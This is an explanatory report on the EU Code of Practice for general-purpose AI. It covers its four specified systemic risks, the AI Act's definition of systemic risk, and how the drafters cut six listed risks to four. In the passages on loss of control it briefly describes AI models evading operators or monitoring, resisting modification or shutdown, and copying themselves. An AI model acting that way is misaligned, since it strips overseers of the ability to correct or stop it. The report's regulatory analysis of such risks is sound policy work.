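# Specified systemic risks in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

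## What is the Code of Practice, and what does its list of specified systemic risks do?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, in the European Union. Independent experts wrote it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it on 10 July 2025. The Code gives companies one way to show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models in a binding law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of these models. The third and longest chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced models. An appendix to that chapter names four "specified systemic risks" that signatories with such models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological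 and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

### Which models, and which duties

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. This definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech, for example, falls outside the definition even at 10^24 operations, because it performs one narrow task.

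Above this first tier sits a second. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first figure. Such a model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. (Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk itself; in brief, it is a risk of large-scale harm specific to capabilities of that order.)

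A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most capable. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the company learns of the decision, according to the Commission's published answers on the guidelines. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Publishing a model as open source does not exempt it at this tier.

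The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in scope. They said so in a statement that accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. As examples of models, they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading systems of mid-2025. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better one.

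Article 55 of the Act places four duties on the providers of these models, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must track and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and tampering.

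### Why the Code contains a list

The second of those duties is the hard one to apply, because Article 55 does not list the risks a provider must assess. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described the Act as "relatively vague" on how providers should implement it. Article 56 addresses this through codes of practice, which are to cover the type and nature of systemic risks. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, encourages the drafting of these codes. According to Recital 116, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, drafters should use the codes to build a "risk taxonomy", a classification of the types of systemic risk, their nature and their sources (European Commission, *Recital 116*).

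Appendix 1 of the safety chapter follows that wording almost item by item. It begins with five broad types of risk, goes on to the characteristics that make a risk systemic and to the sources from which such risks arise, and closes with the four specified risks. The drafters reached this version after three rounds of consultation, which cut an earlier and longer list. In plain terms, the entries are these:

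1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model could make it much easier for someone to cause an attack or accident with such weapons or materials, or could make the result much worse.
2. Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence: a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure such as power or water systems.
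4. Harmful manipulation: someone could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The entries for weapons and cyber-attacks mostly concern people who misuse a model, although the weapons entry also covers accidents. The entry for loss of control concerns the model's own behaviour.

### From the list to a decision

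The list matters because signatories use it in a four-step assessment under Commitments 2 to 5 of the chapter. A signatory completes this assessment at least once before it places a model on the market, and again when circumstances change enough to require it. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as a given amount of training compute or a widening of user access.

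The first step is to identify systemic risks (Commitment 2). The signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, examines their characteristics and decides which are systemic. It must also include the four specified risks, whatever it thinks of them. For each systemic risk identified this way, it then writes scenarios of how the harm might occur.

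The signatory then analyzes each identified risk (Commitment 3). It collects information that does not depend on the particular model, such as research literature and records of past incidents. It tests the model, identifies how the model could contribute to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. After release, it monitors how people use the model.

The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4), and here the list has a second effect. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable (Measure 4.1, Future of Life Institute edition). In either case, it must add a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or its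 safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and together.

If the signatory finds the risks unacceptable, it must mitigate them (Commitment 5). It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted users. Commitment 6 covers protecting the model from theft. The signatory then assesses the model again, starting from the first step.

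A company whose new model is poor at finding software flaws must still assess the risk of cyber offence. It has to write at least one scenario, test the model and compare the result with its tiers before it can conclude that the risk is acceptable. The work can be modest, because the chapter ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk. For an environmental harm, the company could finish much sooner if its analysis in the first step led it to conclude that the harm was not systemic.

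The list leaves each signatory to decide how much risk is acceptable by setting its own risk tiers and standard of acceptability. A signatory may later revise its safety framework, the document that contains the tiers, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. CSET considers it critical that companies set their tiers and standards beforehand, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is due. This slightly overstates the constraint, because a company can still make a late change as long as it reports the change to the AI Office.

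### What signing does, and what it does not do

Commentators disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows it complies with the Act. The French law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), likewise expected adherence to bring a "presumption of compliance". But the American firm Paul, Weiss stressed that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and serves as guidance on existing duties.

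Under the AI Act, providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. In the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, paragraph 4 allows providers to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The paragraph reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that comply with such a standard. Article 55 makes the same distinction for the systemic-risk duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

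A signatory that follows the Code has good reason to expect that it will satisfy Article 55, but it has no legal guarantee. The Commission could in principle find that a signatory had followed every measure and still fallen short. That would be awkward for it, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

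Signing has practical advantages, which probably explain why the word "presumption" caught on. The European Commission (2025) commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Because of the comparison with the Code, the list also has some effect on non-signatories. They have not promised to assess the four risks, but they should expect to have to explain any they leave out.

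A company may withdraw its signature at any time. It may also decline to sign a chapter, but it then loses the easier route to compliance for the duties that chapter covers. An amended Code would not automatically bind existing signatories. The Commission would send them the new text and invite them to sign it.

### Who has signed, and since when the duties apply

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the Code in September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Pleias and ServiceNow. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It has accepted the same commitments on the four specified risks as OpenAI and Google.

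Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication, that it would not sign, and it is not on the September 2026 list of signatories. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of large models, are also absent, though this does not mean that they publicly refused to sign. All three companies remain subject to the Act for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market.

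The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies assess the four risks. Many of the smaller firms may have no model near the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission lets such firms opt in to the safety chapter if they say which of their models they will apply it to. The list has also become shorter since 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Withdrawals or mergers could explain the drop, but the Commission's list shows only current names.

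The duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith, and to work with them towards full adherence. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including through fines. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

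## What does the AI Act mean by systemic risk?

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the extent of that duty depends on how Article 3(65) defines the term. The definition has two possible readings. A narrow reading covers only dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon. A wide reading also covers discrimination, false information and other harms that a popular model could cause to large numbers of people.

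The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where economists use it for the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that the AI Act departs from this usage, because many of the risks it covers come from a model's interaction with society. Financial law is therefore little help in interpreting the Act. Legislators added the term late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT forced them to deal with general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), written a month after the political agreement of December 2023, listed the fit between systemic risk and highly capable models as one of the Act's difficulties.

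### The definition, phrase by phrase

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Point 2 of the Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so two models can pose the same kind of risk at very different levels.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only by comparison with the most advanced models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects this standard to change as models improve. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status because rivals have overtaken it, even though its risks and uses have not changed. The compute threshold reduces the problem because older models trained with more than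 10^25 operations are still presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This phrase probably reflects the Act's legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support its internal market. If "market" means only commerce, a harm to democracy or human dignity counts only when it has economic consequences. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader interpretation, in which the Union market covers the legal order that shapes it, including fundamental rights. They concede that the wording is not conclusive and would like the legislators to delete the phrase.

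The market impact can be "due to their reach", where "their" most naturally refers to the models, or due to negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait until someone has been harmed. The environment is not on this list, although the Act's separate definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to it.

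Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This chain runs from a model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products. A bias in the model, for example, can reappear in every recruitment tool built on it.

### The examples in Recital 110 and the criteria in Annex XIII

The Act's explanatory text gives a fuller picture of what the legislators had in mind. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives an open-ended set of examples. They begin with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. Next come harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The recital then lists concerns that international approaches have identified so far:

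- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control when a model does not follow human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance through lower barriers to developing weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the effects of interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
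- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination against individuals, communities or societies;
- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights;
- a single event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

The Code's four named risks correspond to only part of this list. Recital 110 also states that systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach". The factors that influence them include a model's reliability, fairness, security and autonomy, its access to tools, and how its developer releases it.

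Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a model that the Commission considers equivalent to the most advanced ones. Some describe the model itself, such as its number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, the computation used to train it, and its autonomy. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from when the Code was still in draft, notes that the number of users is also a criterion. It states that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model and extends what it can do.

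### Two readings of "specific"

Most of the disagreement is about the word "specific". On what can be called the capability reading, a risk is systemic only if it arises from frontier capabilities. On the model reading, frontier capabilities only determine which models the law covers, and once a model is covered, all its large-scale effects on the five protected interests count. The practical stakes became clear during the drafting of the Code, when participants disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights.

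The wording of the definition supports the capability reading. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", so requiring a provider to trace each risk to those capabilities follows the text. The Commission's guidelines apply the same reasoning to providers that contest their classification. Under the guidelines, a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities.

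However, the strictest reading of "specific" cannot be right. If it covered only harms found in the most advanced models, hardly anything would qualify. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also assist with cyber-attacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, so they propose comparing levels of risk. If an advanced model makes a biological attack significantly more likely or severe than a less advanced model would, the extra risk is specific to the advanced capabilities. This fits both the definition of risk as probability combined with severity and the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks grow with capability.

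Comparing levels still does not explain the references to reach. The definition mentions reach separately from negative effects, and the recital lists both reach and capability as things that increase systemic risk. If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII mainly because it had an enormous number of users, its provider would have to assess systemic risks under Article 55. On the capability reading, that assessment would have nothing to cover if none of the model's risks arose from frontier capabilities. A defender of this reading could reply that designation treats the model's impact as equivalent to high-impact capabilities, but the definition of systemic risk does not mention equivalents.

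False statements by models, usually called hallucinations, are also hard to fit under the capability reading. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its more capable successor, GPT-4. If the rate falls as capability rises, each answer from a more capable model carries less risk, though the total harm may grow as more people use it. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" to including this risk, because more capable models may phrase false claims more persuasively, which may make people more likely to act on them.

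Under the model reading, a risk can be specific to a group of models for reasons other than their capabilities, for instance because they are the ones that hundreds of millions of people use. This reading therefore easily accounts for risks that come from a model's reach, and it explains why Recital 110 lists discrimination and threats to privacy next to nuclear risks. It also matches how some authorities summarise the law. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, describes systemic risks as specific to a model that has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines open with a similar summary that refers to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

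The weak point of this reading is that it makes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" almost redundant. Article 51 already uses high-impact capabilities to decide which models are covered. If the words had no further function in the definition of systemic risk, the legislators could have left them out. The support from Recital 110 is also limited, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

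Hacker and colleagues consider a related interpretation that would keep the wording and still admit most of the same risks. High-impact capabilities would include anything an advanced model can do, such as producing text or images, even if ordinary models can do it too. They would welcome this result but reject the argument, because Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which makes little sense if the term includes skills that almost every model has. They conclude that the comparison of risk levels is the best interpretation of the law as it stands. That seems right on the articles, but their argument from the guidelines is weaker than they suggest. The paragraphs they cite deal with whether a model belongs in the regulated class, and the result is the same under both readings.

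### A biased hiring tool under each reading

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model trained with more than 10^25 operations runs inside recruitment software used by thousands of European employers, and it wrongly marks down some applicants from an ethnic minority.

The bias easily meets most of the definition. Discrimination is a negative effect on fundamental rights, and the bias spreads along the value chain because each recruitment tool inherits it from the model. The impact could be significant even on a purely economic view of the Union market because, as Hacker and colleagues argue, biased hiring prevents a good match between workers and jobs. On the model reading, this is enough, and the provider has to treat the bias as a systemic risk.

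The capability reading requires a comparison with a less advanced model. Suppose the advanced model wrongly marks down 3 in every 100 minority applicants, and an older model in the same software would do the same. Among a million such applicants, 30,000 would suffer discrimination, but none of it would be due to the advanced capabilities, so the risk would not be systemic. If the older model wrongly marked down only 1 in 100, the advanced model would add 20,000 cases, which might well be significant enough to count as systemic.

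The result also depends on what would have happened without the advanced model. Employers might never have trusted an older model with the task and might have kept reading applications themselves. In that case, the right comparison is with human recruiters, who have biases too, and the advanced model's capabilities matter because they led employers to hand over the decision. Neither the definition nor the recital specifies which comparison a provider should use.

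The evidence on bias and model size, which Hacker and colleagues describe as mixed, does not settle the matter either. Some research by Anthropic found that larger models trained on human or AI feedback showed less explicit bias, while other work on the Llama and GPT families found that implicit bias, which shows up in a model's associations and choices, seemed to increase with size. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, because advanced models are deployed more widely and users trust them more. But wide deployment is a form of reach, and it is hard to call a harm specific to a model's capabilities when the same error rate affects more people. Their conclusion is easier to defend on the model reading than on the interpretation they endorse.

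Even if a provider escapes this duty, the Act gives applicants some protection, because recruitment software can count as a high-risk AI system, which has separate rules. Legislators postponed the duties for employment systems, which will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). These duties fall mainly on the recruitment tool's provider and do not require the underlying model's developer to look for the same bias across all the model's other uses.

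### How the Digital Services Act handles the same term

The EU had already used the term systemic risk in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. That law gives no definition. Instead, Article 34(1) lists four groups of risk that very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights;
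3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The Digital Services Act names non-discrimination in its group of risks to fundamental rights. If a platform's recommendation system showed well-paid jobs mostly to men, the platform could not argue that smaller or older platforms did the same and that the risk therefore fell outside the law. The Digital Services Act also does not require market impact, although it rests on the same Treaty article as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Scholars have criticised its list of risks for leaving the boundaries open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms.

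Both laws can apply when a platform builds a model into its service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act should be presumed to have fulfilled the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks not covered by the Digital Services Act emerge in the model. This presumption makes most sense if the two laws cover many of the same risks, which gives the model reading some further support. On a strict capability reading, discrimination and election interference would often be systemic risks under the Digital Services Act but not under the AI Act.

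### What the Commission has said

The Commission has published several descriptions of systemic risk, and they do not all support the same reading. Its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on the same day as the guidelines, states that systemic risks "include risks to fundamental rights and safety", as well as loss of control. This is consistent with the model reading, but also with the capability reading, because a fundamental-rights risk can arise from frontier capabilities.

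In its guidelines, the Commission says that mitigations a provider has adopted or planned are no reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class, because the model still poses the risks and the provider must keep assessing them. The safeguards count later, when the provider has to show that it has mitigated the risks. The Commission therefore rejects the argument by Hacker and colleagues that a model with high-impact capabilities should escape classification if, thanks to near-perfect guardrails, it presents no systemic risk.

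Guidance from 2026 adds little to help choose between the readings. An August 2026 version of the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions that "some powerful AI models that are widely used" could pose systemic risks. This combines capability and reach without explaining how they relate. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, another set of answers from the AI Office covers how systemic-risk classification relates to compute thresholds. That relationship determines which models are in scope, but not which of their risks count as systemic.

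The legislators left the definition in Articles 3(64) and 3(65) unchanged in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, although they narrowed the meaning of "safety component", a term from the rules on high-risk systems. The Code could not settle the definition either, because the Commission had told its drafters that defining the Act's key concepts was outside their task. The Commission will base its enforcement on its own guidelines, but these do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

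## How did the drafters get from six risks to four?

The drafters had to name risks while the Act's definition of systemic risk could still be read in two ways. Their list had six risks in November 2024, five in December and four in March 2025, and the final Code of July 2025 kept four. They merged automated AI research into loss of control and removed large-scale discrimination from the required list with only a brief explanation.

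### Who wrote the drafts

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. It chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. The groups and their leaders were:

- Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright: Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert as co-chairs, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs.
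- Working Group 2, on risk assessment: Matthias Samwald as chair, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl.
- Working Group 3, on technical ways to reduce risk: Yoshua Bengio as chair, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
- Working Group 4, on governance: Marietje Schaake as chair, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

Samwald's group, Working Group 2, was responsible for the risk taxonomy. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the form on which participants commented, lists the taxonomy under that group alone and the rules based on it under all three safety groups.

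Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The initial consultation received 427 submissions, and the surveys on the November and December drafts received 354 and 336. The drafters also held workshops for model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. It is hard to tell who influenced the list, because the drafters often credit a change to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders.

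Work began in October 2024 on a tight timetable. The European Commission published a draft on 14 November, and participants had only until 28 November to comment. The drafters finished the code about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. They had described the March draft as the penultimate one, so most readers first saw the July wording in the finished text.

### The list in four versions

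In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues asked signatories to treat six risks as systemic. The same thirteen people cut the list to five in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and to four in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Samwald and colleagues kept those four in the final chapter but reworded them.

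| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the list | Types of systemic risks (6) | Selected systemic risks (5) | Selected types of systemic risk (4) | Specified systemic risks (4) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Weapons attacks | Weapons attacks, including lower barriers for malicious actors | Attacks or accidents; lower barriers or greater impact | Attacks or accidents involving weapons or materials |
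| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities, such as finding or exploiting software flaws | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | As in December, with "operational use" added | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Renamed "loss of human oversight" | Renamed "loss of control" | Loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
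| Automated AI research | Own entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | No entry of its own |
| Manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation and disinformation | Large-scale manipulation that threatens rights or democratic values | Targeted distortion of people's behaviour, including that of high-stakes decision-makers | Distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |
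| Discrimination | Own entry | Own entry | Among the other types "for potential consideration" | Not on the list; a possible risk to fundamental rights |
| Risks outside the list | Signatories may identify more | Signatories commit to considering a further list | Signatories add others that are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Signatories must follow a process for finding others |

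The bottom row, on risks outside the list, matters as much as the entries above it. The November 2024 draft made looking for further risks optional. The December draft would have committed signatories to considering a second list, which ranged from privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material to economic stability and non-human welfare. In March, the drafters wrote that signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, as long as it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But their commentary on the same draft described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A provider could easily have read this as making everything outside the four optional. The final Code leaves less room for that reading, because it requires every signatory to search for other risks.

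Being on the list also began to matter more in March, when the drafters made systemic risk tiers mandatory only for the four selected risks. Commenters had told them that tiers might not suit others. The drafters also asked for best efforts to produce quantitative indicators for at least those four. A risk dropped from the list therefore lost both its guaranteed place in the assessment and the strictest measurement requirements.

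### What happened to automated AI research

The November draft listed automated AI research as a risk because the drafters feared that using models for research and development "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and lead to unpredictable new models with systemic risk. In December, they moved this concern into the entry on loss of human oversight.

The drafters gave no specific reason for the merger, but it is probably explained by their general comment on the December draft that capabilities are not risks in themselves and belong in the analysis of where risks come from. The ability to carry out AI research fits that description, because it causes harm only if something else goes wrong. Accordingly, the December draft also lists automated research among the sources of risk.

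The merger gradually narrowed the concern. The December entry still mentions research that models "could greatly accelerate". By March 2025, the concern was about models that do research autonomously, which could lead to the unpredictable emergence of new systemic-risk models "without adequate risk mitigations". Suppose a company used a model to run experiments ten times faster while its staff kept full control of the results. The November entry would have covered the acceleration, which might leave regulators and competitors too little time to react. Under the March entry, the company would have had to ask only whether the process could produce dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

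### The selection considerations

The drafters published no criteria for choosing the six risks in the November 2024 draft. In a box of open questions, they asked readers which considerations should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add first, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. The draft's section on the nature of systemic risks only described how risks can differ. For instance, a risk could emerge gradually or suddenly, and could have a low impact and a high probability or the reverse.

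In December, the drafters turned some of these descriptions into reasons for selecting a risk. They wrote that they had used the following considerations to identify the five entries:

- From the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact, and arises from the models' reach or from negative effects on the interests that the definition protects.
- From the nature of the risk: harm can come faster than defences and decisions can respond (high velocity); it can compound or cascade through several layers of systems or society; it is very difficult or impossible to reverse; and a few people or events can cause it (asymmetric impact).
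- From practice: major international frameworks recognise the risk sufficiently (coverage); a provider can meaningfully assess it at its own level; and existing work has shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed (established practice).

On which risks to cover, the drafters pointed to the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body and an OECD study of future AI risks.

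The drafters did not state how many considerations a risk had to meet, or whether any of them was essential. This matters because the considerations can conflict. For example, a new risk might be severe but fail the practical considerations because nobody had yet learned to measure it.

### How the five December entries fare

The drafters published no assessment of each entry, but their considerations are clear enough to apply.

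Weapons fit the criteria best. A small group that released a pathogen could cause harm that spreads quickly, overwhelms hospitals and cannot be undone. A chemical attack would not spread from person to person, so the entry's fit depends heavily on biological weapons. Cyber offence also fits well, since a few attackers could disable systems on which many others depend. It meets the irreversibility criterion less well, because an operator can often restore its systems from backups.

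There is a strong case that loss of human oversight is specific to advanced capabilities, because a weak model could hardly evade its operators for long. A large-scale loss of control might also be irreversible. The evidence is more of a problem. To meet the threshold for established practice, existing work need only show that some aspects of the risk can be assessed. A test of whether a model tries to avoid monitoring would do that, but it would reveal little about how likely a large-scale loss is. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected to this kind of uncertainty in its 2024 comments on the November draft, which it thought favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over proven harms to fundamental rights.

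Manipulation fits the criteria only partly. Persuading a population usually takes time, which counts against high velocity, but an election won by deception is hard to reverse. A provider can test in an experiment whether its model changes people's minds, but the effect on an election also depends on social media platforms and political campaigns. The drafters had allowed for cases like this by accepting that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it.

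Discrimination fits the criteria better than its later removal from the list would suggest. It harms fundamental rights and can affect many people. The December entry gave the example of one model passing discriminatory patterns to many downstream applications, which is a form of compounding. Discrimination also meets the practical considerations, because researchers already had tests for bias, and Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the concerns that international approaches had identified. All five December entries have a counterpart in that recital, so the drafters could not have used it to choose between them.

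The December entry on discrimination is weakest on the first consideration. It begins with "risks from model propensities", or what a model tends to do, but the Act's definition refers to high-impact capabilities. In the same list, the drafters did describe manipulation as specific to capabilities, such as autonomy and persuasion. They also excluded intentional misuse from the discrimination entry, which removed the cases where greater capability would most obviously help a wrongdoer. As worded, discrimination was therefore the entry most vulnerable to a stricter test of what the definition covers.

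### The reason given for removing discrimination

That stricter test came in March 2025. The drafters' note on the March draft gives two reasons for the shorter list. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they considered some earlier candidates serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Discrimination was the only December entry that disappeared, so the explanation must be meant to cover it, although the note does not mention it.

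The argument from specificity is the better of the two. It follows the capability reading of Article 3(65) and matches the weakness in the December wording. But a risk arising from a propensity could still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The March entries on manipulation and loss of control both mention propensities. A tendency to deceive, for example, becomes more dangerous as a model gets better at deceiving. The drafters would have needed to show that bias does not similarly worsen with capability, and the evidence on that is mixed.

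The argument that other laws already cover a dropped risk is weaker. It does not appear among the December considerations, and the Act's definition does not exclude risks that other laws also address. It would also apply to manipulation, which the drafters kept. The Act bans certain manipulative AI practices, and the March entry on manipulation refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. The drafters could answer that the ban applies to AI systems, whereas the Code makes developers test the underlying model. But the same distinction applies to discrimination, because the Act's rules on recruitment software fall mainly on the provider of the recruitment tool. Overlap with other laws may be a good reason to give a risk lower priority, but it does not explain why the drafters kept manipulation and dropped discrimination.

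The March draft still mentions discrimination. It lists the risk to non-discrimination among other types for potential consideration, includes discriminatory bias among the propensities that can give rise to systemic risk, and covers the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics in its manipulation entry. CDT's response to the March draft (2025) nevertheless complained that the selected risks no longer included bias, discrimination or privacy.

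The drafters also removed the practical considerations, arguing that these could change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. There is a good case for removing them, because requiring wide international recognition makes it harder to add a new risk, and requiring established practice favours risks that companies already know how to test. But discrimination had done well on those considerations, so removing them also removed some of the best arguments for keeping it on the list.

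In December, the drafters used the remaining considerations to explain why the five selected risks were on the list. In March, the considerations informed only the selection of other systemic risks, and the drafters listed "specific to advanced capabilities" first. A provider that found a new risk would have had to weigh its speed, scale and reversibility, but the four named risks were selected regardless of these factors.

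### How the wording of the other entries changed

In the first two drafts, the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covered weapons attacks. In March 2025, the drafters extended it to "attacks or accidents", so it could now include harm without a malicious actor, such as a laboratory worker releasing a dangerous substance after following a model's faulty instructions. They also added cases in which a model increases the impact of an attack. The earlier drafts had stressed lower barriers to entry, which mainly describes help for people who lack the necessary skills. The new wording fits much better with the case of an expert who could already build a weapon but uses a model to make it deadlier. The final Code refers to materials as well as weapons.

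The November entry on cyber offence referred to offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting software flaws, with no minimum scale. Read literally, it covered a model that could find a minor bug in a small website. From December onwards, the entry covered only capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. This again separates what a model can do from the harm that might result. In March, the drafters added "operational use", which extended the examples from preparing an attack to carrying it out.

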